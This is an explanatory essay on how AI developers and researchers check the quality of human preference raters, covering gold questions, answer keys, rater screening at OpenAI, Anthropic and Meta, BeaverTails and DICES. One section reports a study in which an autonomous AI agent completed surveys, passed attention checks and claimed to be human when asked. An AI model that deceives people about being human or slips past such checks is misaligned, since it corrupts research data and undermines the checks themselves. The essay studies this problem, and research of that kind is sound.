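In Checco and colleagues' simulations, raters needed pooled counts to recognize gold questions because these looked the same as the rest. Preference raters may be able to recognize them without pooled counts, because so few pairs have an answer beyond reasonable dispute. CrowdFlower's example job of 1,000 items needed 37 gold questions to avoid repeats. If the developer of a similar preference job can find only 12 suitable pairs, the busiest raters will see each one about three times, and two long chatbot responses are easy to remember when one contains a strange mistake.

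Gold pairs also look different from ordinary ones. To make the answer certain, the developer usually needs a response with an obvious fault, such as one that ignores the question or gives instructions for making a poison. If most ordinary pairs contain two fluent, reasonable responses, raters will soon suspect that any obvious fault is a test. They can then choose the better response in those pairs at a glance and guess on the rest.

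Raters can pass the gold questions and judge other pairs poorly even if they can't tell which questions are gold. Someone who spends ten seconds on every pair will notice glaring faults and pass the gold questions, but will often miss the details that should decide a close comparison.

Developers can make gold questions less conspicuous by adding clear-cut pairs that don't count toward the score, though they then pay for labels they don't need. They can also make the fault in a gold question harder to spot, for instance by putting one false date in a polished response. But some careful raters will overlook it, so a single miss is weak evidence of carelessness.

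### Raters who ask a language model

A rater who pastes every item into a chatbot doesn't need to know which ones are gold. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood tested an AI agent that completed surveys on its own, which passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also stayed consistent with its invented age, income and education, and claimed to be human when asked.

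A current model can easily pass attention checks and answer clear-cut gold questions, so neither can show that a person did the work. A rater who copies the model's choices may earn a better gold score than a careful colleague. The developer then gets the model's judgments of the close pairs instead of the human judgments it wanted, and can't tell from the gold score.

Researchers dispute how often this happens, partly because they have counted different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot and agents that work alone. They object that Westwood showed that an agent could complete a survey, but not that it could open an account and keep it while a platform monitored its behavior. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, and another used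 to advise it.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1 percent or less on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor and looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms were a much larger problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built its detector, and Westwood noted that outside researchers could not test the detector. Gordon and colleagues also gave the survey to three chatbots, which did better than people on nearly all the quality measures.

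*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reported much higher figures. Between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people who took them in person. Some of those who failed may have been inattentive humans, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room.

For preference work, people who consult a chatbot are probably the more important case. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific. Sixty-eight percent had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1 percent of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The histories record what people did, so they are better evidence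 than a survey or a detector, but they don't cover other chatbots, which most of the participants also used.

AI use can be much higher in a particular job. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025. They suspected fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific and more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk of using AI to help write their answers. They based these estimates on behavior such as copying and pasting, and each group had about 50 people. When they asked a separate Prolific group not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but the rate on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but also led to worse data.

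The evidence on people who train chatbots for a living is mostly anecdotal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies managing such contractors audit their work for AI use. An earlier case involved the labeling company Scale AI, whose contractors helped train Google's systems. Internal documents described by Futurism contain complaints about "GPT-generated thought processes" among the spam these contractors submitted in 2023 and 2024. None of these reports shows what share of preference labels came from a model.

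### How platforms and researchers have responded

Many researchers still rely on attention checks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from crowdworkers. Of these researchers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among the 31 who had taken precautions in advance, 19 had used attention checks and 21 had warned participants about AI.

Prolific has turned to checks on identity and behavior. *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) describes identity documents, live video selfies that participants must repeat without notice, and software that looks for signs of AI in written answers. The company says this software has a precision of 98.7 percent, meaning that nearly all the answers it flags do involve AI, but precision doesn't measure how many cases the software misses. In February 2026 Prolific added a check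 for autonomous agents, and Bradley, its chief executive, promised researchers twice the cost of any response found to come from one.

These measures do not cover chatbot help with most preference labels. According to Prolific, its check for chatbot help covers only free-text questions, while its check for agents covers every type of question but looks for automated behavior. Neither covers a rater who asks a chatbot which response is better and then clicks on A, because the rater has typed no answer and is not a bot. Sehgal and colleagues found choices, ratings or other short fixed answers in about half of the AI-assisted submissions. Researchers can add their own tests of typing speed or screen focus, but Prolific warns that such tests wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes.

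Prolific also lowers a participant's quality score when researchers reject their work, but researchers rarely do. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. Because 5 percent of the participants produced 64 percent of the assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each person across many studies. A single job with a dozen gold questions is unlikely to identify these participants.

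## How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their preference raters in 2022

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of how they chose people to compare chatbot responses. OpenAI, which had tried other arrangements in two earlier projects, tested applicants against answers its own researchers had written. Anthropic read samples of the raters' conversations and kept those who wrote well, without scoring their labels.

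### OpenAI's earlier projects

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an OpenAI project in which raters picked the best of four texts, such as four summaries of a Reddit post. Scale AI handled quality control with a form of gold question. It taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected items on which several of them agreed, mixed these into freelancers' work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

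These gold questions contained text from the original language model, while the ordinary items contained text from the model in training. As training changed that model's writing, the gold questions became recognizable.

OpenAI's researchers later labeled a sample of the items themselves. Two researchers chose the same summary 61 percent of the time, where random choice would give 25 percent. Two of Scale's raters agreed 46 percent of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38 percent of the time. Perhaps the trusted raters shared an idea of a good summary that the researchers did not hold, and the gold questions selected freelancers who held it. The margins of error are wide, though, and the pattern reversed in a task about choosing the most cheerful text.

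For its next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI used its own researchers' choices as the answer key. New raters went through paid training in which they sometimes saw which of two summaries the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. These raters could then discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room or on video calls. On the comparisons the researchers had labeled most heavily, raters agreed with them 77 percent of the time.

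### InstructGPT's screening test

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had to respond to almost anything a customer typed, including sensitive requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. The screening test had four parts:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Applicants marked prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had labeled the same texts.
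- **Ranking responses.** Applicants ranked several responses to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers measured how well the rankings matched their own.
- **Writing responses.** Applicants answered sensitive prompts that required nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Describing their own knowledge.** Applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups but could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

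OpenAI's researchers used their own answers as the answer key for both flagging and ranking. They looked for 75 percent agreement with those answers on each task, and a score of 6 out of 7 for writing. These cutoffs were soft, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results.

Passing the flagging test showed that a rater could recognize sensitive text, but not that they knew which response to prefer. OpenAI first told raters who labeled training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, then told those who did the final evaluations to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. In the earlier painkiller example, raters might choose the response that gives the dangerous amount under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions, so a gold question would have needed a different answer key for each.

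OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether a response was "potentially harmful," because answering required them to speculate about how someone would use it. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. A defensible answer key is easier to write for these questions than for a general judgment of harm.

### What the agreement rates show about the test

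The raters who had passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group through the same companies, without a screening test, to see whether the results held for people who had not labeled the training data. These held-out raters agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. The stated margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

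The result shows that raters could reach this level of agreement without the test, but not that the test reduced agreement, because OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random. If the groups judged different comparisons, one set may also have been easier. And the test selected people for agreement with researchers, not with other raters. Two people who always prefer the longer response will agree every time, even when that response contains a false claim that a researcher would notice.

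The test could even have lowered agreement for a good reason, since OpenAI used it to choose people who knew about different cultural groups. To find out whether the test improved the labels, OpenAI would have had to hire some applicants who failed it and compare their labels with those of the applicants who passed, using the same items.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the reward model depended on particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent for the fifth group, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups used in training. The small drop suggests that the raters had much in common, but the check did not include people whom the screening test had excluded.

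### Anthropic's spot-checks of writing

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the opposite choice at Anthropic. Raters talked with a language model and chose between two responses at every turn. They chose the more helpful and honest response for the helpfulness data, but for the harmlessness data they tried to elicit harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two.

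Anthropic wanted to test a training method rather than define helpfulness or harm, so it mostly let raters interpret those words themselves. An answer key written by researchers would have worked against that. Bai and colleagues also had a practical reason not to use one, since they found raters' writing easier to check than their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would be good judges of its responses. They hoped that, for the effort involved, a large and varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter validation.

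The team began with workers in the United States who held Amazon Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80 percent of the data, so the researchers focused on them and judged how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They invited the best to continue, banned a few whose work was very poor, and vetted people from Upwork in a similar way.

Choosing raters by their writing avoids penalizing someone for an unusual opinion, but it assumes, without testing, that good writers are good judges. Good writers can still overlook things. For example, Anthropic's raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, even though they had been told that "lying isn't helpful." A gold question could have tested whether raters checked the links, and it wouldn't have imposed the researchers' views on anything contested. Anthropic also hoped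 to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd," but a group of about 20 people is small for that purpose.

Later, the researchers labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters about 63 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor but suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

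The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it was trained to predict the raters' choices. Learning from many people's labels probably canceled out some individual mistakes and quirks. This somewhat supports Anthropic's preference for quantity, though more labels would not correct a bias that most of the raters shared.

### How much agreement a researcher's key can demand

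Researchers don't always agree with each other either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time on the same comparisons. Across the project, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to 80 percent on the easiest, and reached about 95 percent when they had discussed the comparisons.

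These figures limit what a key can reasonably demand. Suppose one researcher writes the key, and a share p of careful people would choose summary A on a given item. Two careful people picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

A perfect rater, who always picked the majority's choice, would match the key on each item with a probability equal to the majority's share. If every item splits people 84 to 16, two people agree 73 percent of the time and the perfect rater matches the key 84 percent of the time. If people are unanimous on 46 percent of the items and evenly split on the rest, two people still agree 73 percent of the time, but the perfect rater matches the key only 73 percent of the time.

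When researchers agree with each other 73 percent of the time, the highest score a rater can expect is between 73 and 84 percent, unless the rater has learned the personal tastes of whoever wrote the answer key. Raters could not expect to meet a 90 percent agreement rule on such items, like the one used for the safety datasets BeaverTails and Safe RLHF.

Even the 75 percent that OpenAI wanted for InstructGPT could be hard to reach. On a ranking test of 50 comparisons as contentious as the summaries, a researcher with a 73 percent chance of matching a colleague's key on each would reach the cutoff only about 38 percent of the time. If researchers discussed the items first, the key would be more stable, but applicants would have to reach the conclusions of a discussion they had not heard.

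The summarization project also gives some reason to doubt that stricter selection helps. Leaving out raters who agreed less often did not improve the reward model, although OpenAI had already fired the lowest performers. Taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but tripled the number of labels needed.

### Reward models as an answer key

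A developer could use other reward models as the answer key instead of relying on its own researchers. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried this on Anthropic's data. They took eight models that scored well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and counted how many agreed with each label. For 7 percent of the labels, no model agreed, and for another 19 percent, only one to three did. Together, these made up just over 25 percent of all labels, with 39 percent in the harmlessness data and 21 percent in the helpfulness data.

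To find out why, three people relabeled 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. Unlike Anthropic's raters, they could rate both responses as good or both as bad. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability and calculated how common each was in three kinds of problem case.

| Source of unreliability | No model supported the label, and most of the three people rejected it | Most of the three people called both responses bad | The three people disagreed |
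|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste, such as what to visit in San Diego | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria, such as preferring a direct answer or a follow-up question | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

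The percentages come from small samples (at most 40 pairs in the first column), but they show why a label the committee rejects is not necessarily a mistake. Most of the labels that no model supported were clear mistakes, but almost none were in the cases where people disagreed. When both responses were bad, the original rater and the models still had to choose one.

If the committee's eight models each chose independently at random, three or fewer would support the label on 36 percent of pairs, so a low vote on a hard pair is weak evidence against the rater. All eight would disagree with the label on only one pair in 256, so the 7 percent of labels that no model supported are much more informative.

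But the models' votes are not independent, because six of the eight had trained partly on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, and could have learned the same preferences from it. Five had also trained on Anthropic's data, possibly including some of the labels they were judging. If so, they would be more likely to repeat errors in those labels, which could make the labels look more reliable than they are.

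The committee is also least accurate on hard comparisons, where a developer most needs help. The eight models were right on 97 to 99 percent of RewardBench's ordinary chat comparisons but only 50.7 to 76.8 percent of its hard chat comparisons, where guessing would get 50 percent. A developer can reasonably use the committee to mark clear-cut pairs for a second look, as Yeh and colleagues recommend. But a developer who used it as the answer key for contested pairs would fail careful raters for disagreeing with models that are often wrong.

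Yeh and colleagues got better results after cleaning the data. They reversed the labels that no model supported, removed harmlessness pairs with low support, and kept the rest. In 100 comparisons judged by the language model GPT-4o, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 percent of the time against one trained on the original data. However, GPT-4o may share the committee's preferences. A cruder method that reversed every label with low or no support, including many that reflected differences in taste, scored slightly higher when another reward model was the judge.

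### Meta's tests for Llama 2

Meta used a more formal selection process than OpenAI for its 2023 language model, Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers. In the third, applicants graded and ranked responses in 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with the answers Meta's team had given beforehand on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six prompts.

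Passing required 27 matches out of 31, or 87 percent. An applicant with a 73 percent chance of matching the team on each question, which was the OpenAI researchers' agreement rate when comparing summaries, would pass only about 5 percent of the time. An applicant with a 95 percent chance would pass 98 percent of the time. Either Meta chose questions that were much more clear-cut than OpenAI's summaries, or its test rejected many careful people. The description of the test doesn't give the team members' rate of agreement with each other, which would help settle this.

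In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of AI developers' public documents, Chalkidis (2025) doubts whether these tests applied to preference raters as well as to people who wrote example responses. They probably did, at least in part, because Meta says it used them to select people for its "different data collection tasks," and two of the tests included ranking. But the manual review Meta describes, in which content managers approved or rejected work, was designed for written responses. It checked matters such as grammar and consistency with the conversation, so it would help little in judging whether a preference label was sound.

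### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The largest developers now rarely publish accounts this detailed. Chalkidis examined documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, including releases up to August 2025. Most of the information about how these companies selected and trained raters came from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onward added no further information on this. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, outside companies engage and manage its data workers, whose tasks include choosing the better of several outputs.

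The companies may still be checking their raters without disclosing it. Chalkidis suggests that they may be withholding details to protect trade secrets, or because they have little new to report or rely more on feedback from AI systems. The most recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic did not make clear whether human preference labels were used in training.

Smaller projects have continued to publish their methods, and several still use an answer key. In the pilot round for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, raters scored and ranked 100 items with gold labels. For *Play Favorites*, more experienced annotators labeled 210 randomly chosen responses, and the ordinary raters matched these labels 91 percent of the time on average. The random sample was representative of all the responses being rated, but the task had specific guidelines and asked for scores rather than preferences.

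*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a screening test much like OpenAI's. Sixteen raters compared long research reports written by AI. Before starting, each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80 percent of 20 practice pairs and discuss the results with the lead annotator. The researchers had agreed on the answers after extensive discussion, but they gave raters no fixed weights for qualities such as coverage and accuracy because they wanted to learn how people trade these off. If the practice pairs included close comparisons, the test could have excluded people whose trade-offs differed from the researchers'. The discussion with the lead annotator did give raters a chance to explain their choices.

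*PrivacyAlign* (2026) comes closer to Anthropic's approach. Raters recruited through Prolific compared two actions that an AI agent might take, such as two draft messages, and marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant. They also had to explain every preference in writing. A language model scored how specific each explanation was, and the researchers reviewed raters whose explanations it often flagged. They removed all of a rater's labels if they confirmed that the work was poor. Raters could hold any view of privacy as long as they gave reasons that fit the case, although a chatbot can supply such reasons for either choice.

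## BeaverTails and Safe RLHF: the research team's answers as the key

OpenAI used its researchers' answers mainly to decide whom to hire. A group at Peking University went further by also checking every batch of finished work against its own judgments. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting safety dataset. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method that uses the same kind of labels, collected under the same rules.

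Each item in BeaverTails is an exchange made up of a prompt and a response from a small language model. Most of the prompts were written to provoke a harmful answer. Raters labeled each exchange safe or unsafe, then ranked several responses to the same prompt, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. The larger version of the dataset has about 334,000 safety labels for about 100,000 exchanges.

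### A 90 percent test and a 90 percent inspection

The raters worked full time for a labeling company, AIJet Data. The company chose 70 raters from about 200 candidates. Each had matched the research team's answers on at least 90 percent of a screening test. AIJet's reviewers then read all the raters' work. The researchers sampled at least 10 percent of each reviewed batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90 percent of the sample, while rejecting a batch required two researchers.

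Raters can't learn to recognize the test items under this system, because inspectors pick them from ordinary work after the rater has finished. But inspection takes more work than gold questions. A gold question needs only one answer, however many raters see it, while a 10 percent inspection of BeaverTails meant checking more than 33,000 safety labels.

Suppose the researchers sample 100 labels from a batch. If they would agree with 95 percent of the whole batch, it passes 99 percent of the time. At 90 percent it passes 58 percent of the time, and at 85 percent only 10 percent of the time. If raters match the researchers on 95 percent of clear-cut items and 60 percent of contested ones, a batch reaches 90 percent agreement only if no more than one item in seven is contested. A labeling company that wants to be paid therefore has a strong reason to find out how the researchers decide contested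 items.

Ji and colleagues give three reasons for not requiring full agreement: it isn't realistically achievable, the labeling company couldn't afford it, and it might add more of the researchers' own biases to the data. The concern about bias also applies, less strongly, to a 90 percent rule. The remaining 10 percent leaves some room for dissent, but the rule doesn't distinguish considered objections from careless mistakes.

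### Two weeks of rejected batches

For the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch. They agreed with only 60 to 70 percent of the labels, and AIJet urgently asked for in-person meetings.

The same raters had scored at least 90 percent on the screening test. The gap is too large to be luck. If a 20-question test had been as hard as the job, a candidate with a 65 percent chance of matching each answer would have passed about 1 percent of the time, but about 35 percent of candidates passed. The test questions were probably much more clear-cut than the daily work, or covered only part of it.

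At this stage, raters judged an exchange's safety and ranked the responses in a single pass, using a general idea of harmlessness. They disagreed with the researchers about whether being false made a response harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle sensitive topics such as marijuana legalization and gun control. These disputes also invalidated many of the rankings, because the researchers considered a ranking meaningful only if the safety labels behind it were right.

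Ji and colleagues concluded that their own criteria had been too simple, whereas a manager who looked only at the agreement rate might have replaced the raters.

### From one general judgment to 14 categories

The researchers split the work into two stages. In the first, raters decided whether an exchange posed a risk in each of 14 categories, including privacy violation, self-harm and controversial topics. An exchange counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. In the second stage, raters saw the responses with their safety labels and ranked them, always placing safe responses above unsafe ones. They could flag a safety label they thought was wrong, and the researchers would review it.

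Suppose a user asks whether marijuana should be legal, and a chatbot replies, "Yes, and only ignorant people still oppose it." Under the original approach, one rater might consider this harmful because it encourages drug use, while another might see a rude but ordinary political opinion. Under the new guideline, responses on controversial topics should stay neutral and present both sides, and strong opinions are unsafe. Raters now only have to check whether the response takes a side. This one does, so it is unsafe, while a response that sets out the main arguments for and against legalization would be safe. The item could now serve as a gold question, because supporters and opponents of legalization can give the same answer and a researcher can point to the words that decide it.

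The people who wrote the rule, rather than the raters, made the contested value judgment that a chatbot shouldn't take sides. Raters still have to decide which moral questions are open, because the guideline treats some as settled, such as whether Hitler was a bad person. A rule can also be easy to check but hard to defend. For example, the guideline's category for violence and incitement includes encouraging users to take part in demonstrations, so a rater who sees no harm in inviting someone to a lawful protest would get the item wrong.

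The guideline settles the dispute about false responses by counting an error as unsafe only if it concerns personal safety, law or morality. In one example, a user asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt. The response says yes, if the user controls other sources of salt, and the guideline labels this response unsafe because it contains a scientific error. But the World Health Organization recommends that adults eat less than 5 grams of salt a day, and 4,000 milligrams is only 4 grams. The researchers may have been thinking of sodium. A rater who knew the recommendation would have good reason to dispute the key, but agreement would be highest if all raters learned the guideline's answer.

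Splitting one judgment into 14 also creates more chances for error. If a rater wrongly sees a risk in 1 percent of cases in each category, and these errors are independent, the rater will mark about 13 percent of safe exchanges unsafe. Category errors are less likely to change the overall label of an unsafe exchange, because the categories overlap. Two raters can disagree about whether a response on drug smuggling belongs under drugs or organized crime and still both label it unsafe. For the successor dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used 19 categories and combined human and AI labeling. They say the combination made the labels more consistent, but they found that raters still assigned categories inconsistently.

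### What the rise in agreement measures

Over two months, the researchers' agreement with the batches rose to between 88 and 92 percent. Ji and colleagues say the two-stage system raised agreement by about 15 percent. Whether they mean percentage points or a proportional increase, other causes account for roughly 10 to 15 points of the rise. The raters were gaining experience, and AIJet discussed the raters' questions with the researchers almost daily. AIJet's reviewers also saw each batch before the researchers did, so part of the improvement may have been due to them.

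The agreement rate could have risen because raters understood the task better, for example by learning that a good response can remove the risk in a harmful prompt. It could also have risen because the rule had become clear enough for a newcomer to apply, or because raters and reviewers had learned from rejected batches what the researchers liked, including preferences that nobody had written down.

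A developer could separate these explanations by having careful people who have never spoken to the researchers label the same sample from the written guideline. If they agree with the researchers as often as the experienced raters do, the rule is clear. If they agree much less often, the experienced raters have learned something that isn't in the guideline. It may be legitimate policy, but the developer should write it down.

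Dai and colleagues provide some evidence that the form of the question matters. They had raters compare responses from the first round of training again, giving one overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 61.7 percent of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.0 percent on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on harmlessness. The researchers' approval rate in the 10 percent inspection fell from at least 90 percent to below 80 percent.

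Separate questions are easier because raters no longer have to weigh helpfulness against harm. In Safe RLHF, the researchers make part of that difficult decision instead. One model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and training raises the first score while trying to keep average harm below a limit the researchers set.

Clearer rules can also produce agreement on a wrong answer. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force people into choices they don't believe are valid. In one of their examples, the guidelines for a project to label relationships between people and places assumed that geographic relationships don't change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counts as placing her in the capital,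 although she has plainly left it. The rule also hides how hard the sentence is to classify.

This objection is strongest when labels are meant to describe something beyond the guideline, such as what a sentence means or what people consider harmful. It is weaker in prescriptive annotation, where the guideline defines the right answer.

Under the new system, BeaverTails raters agreed with each other on 81.7 percent of safety labels. The earlier formula for two people's agreement predicts about that much if each rater matches the researchers on 90 percent of items and they depart from the researchers' answers independently. But the raters agreed on only 60.9 percent of harmlessness rankings and 62.4 percent of helpfulness rankings, when guessing between two responses would give 50 percent. The harmlessness figure is low even though the rules fixed the order whenever one response was safe and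 the other wasn't.

The 14 categories made the safety labels fairly easy to check but left the preference labels contested. For two responses of similar safety, the guideline favors the one with more evidence, a more neutral stance and less legal risk, among other things, without specifying which matters most. It also ranks a safe response that offers advice and facts above a bare refusal. In the earlier painkiller example, the answer key listed the refusal as less harmful, and this rule could reverse that answer.

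Two other safety datasets used similar controls and reported modest agreement. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) rejected work from raters who failed easy test questions, and its researchers kept clarifying the guidelines. Its raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. I estimate from BeaverTails' published rates that its safety labels would score about 0.63, though the tasks differed. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a quality team audited 10 to 15 percent of each portion of the data, and the raters agreed about 74 percent of the time.

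### The case for a fixed policy

A developer is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. If the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the developer can't defend itself by pointing out that its raters disagreed. The BeaverTails guideline warns that a wrong answer about safety may bring legal liability. A fixed policy also makes the chatbot's behavior depend less on who labeled each item.

Outsiders can also criticize a written policy. The rule about demonstrations and the mistake about salt are easy to find because the researchers published their guideline. Anthropic let raters interpret harm for themselves, so similar judgments would have been scattered across thousands of individual choices.

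One team's policy becomes a problem when other developers treat it as a record of what people in general prefer. Ji and colleagues call BeaverTails a "human-preference dataset," and acknowledge that their raters' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences it represents. They plan to recruit more widely through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but that will do little to broaden the safety labels if new raters must still match the research team's answers 90 percent of the time. A policy may also suit one country better than another. *PKU-SafeRLHF* lists "discussing private reactionary topics" as a minor harm to national security, an item that many developers elsewhere would leave out of their answer key.

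A developer can enforce a policy and still learn where people dispute it by asking raters first what the rule requires and then whether they agree with it. Only the first answer needs a key. BeaverTails asked raters how certain they were of each label, but that doesn't measure whether they agreed with the rule, because a rater can be certain what a rule requires and also certain that it is wrong.

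### Telling a different policy from a mistake

Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails exchanges as safe or unsafe without giving them a guideline. The study focused on drugs and weapons, and any two models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the exchanges, depending on the pair.

The models split almost evenly on a response that recommended a "reputable writing company" to a user who wanted to buy a term paper. Raters could probably settle this case with the BeaverTails guideline, which lists cheating and plagiarized papers as unethical behavior. The models were also almost evenly split on a response that explained how to make a floor slippery. The guideline lists pranks too, but raters would have to guess why the user was asking.

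Oesterling and colleagues estimate that new human raters could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the smaller version of BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 exchanges. Labels from models working without a guideline are weak evidence for this estimate, but the dataset's own figures are consistent with it. Its raters had the guideline and still disagreed on about 18 percent of safety labels in the larger version. At that rate, a second rater would change about 5,500 labels in the smaller version.

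Oesterling and colleagues investigate the causes of such conflicts by inferring each labeler's policy from its labels. They first compile a list of 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as weaponry and ways of taking drugs, and use software to mark which ones appear in each exchange. Then, for each labeler, they fit a simple set of rules that predicts its choices. For example, the rules for GPT-4o predict "unsafe" if an exchange mentions explosives, or both substances and ways of taking drugs. Comparing two labelers' rules shows where their policies differ.

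As a test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The method recovered the difference from the labels alone. Scattered mistakes should not produce this pattern, because they don't depend on what the text contains.

A consistent misunderstanding does leave a pattern, so someone still has to compare the rules with the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues did this for a set of human-labeled conversations and found that some raters had made the mistake mentioned earlier of judging the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's response. Others chose "unsafe" when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough, so the researchers treated this as a gap in the policy.

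The method is better at finding patterns than at judging single labels. On BeaverTails, the rules correctly predicted 71 to 83 percent of the language models' labels, so they were wrong about as often as two models disagreed, or more often. The rules also show what labelers disagree about, but not why, and they need a lot of data from each person. Each human rater in the study had labeled 350 conversations, while a rater in an ordinary job might answer only a dozen or so gold questions.

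## DICES: expert safety labels against a hundred raters

The BeaverTails researchers rejected work until the raters' labels matched their own. In *DICES Dataset*, a Google team (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead kept every rater's answer and stored an expert's label next to it. They didn't use the expert labels to screen the raters, so readers can use the data to see what would have happened if they had.

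### How Google collected the labels

DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Its more balanced part, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. In every conversation, the same 123 raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply, whereas most labeling projects collect only three to five labels per item.

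The raters answered 16 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes," unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure," and safe otherwise.

Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They came reasonably close on ethnicity but less so on age. Of the 104 raters whose work they kept, 49 were from Generation Z.

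The expert labels came from Google's trust and safety staff, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labeled each conversation and a pool of five checked the label. A label checked this way is weaker evidence than five independent labels, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's answer may tend to accept it.

### Removing 19 raters without gold questions

After the work was finished, the researchers removed 19 raters, or 15 percent, for poor quality, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The median time was 120 seconds, and they calculated how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that.

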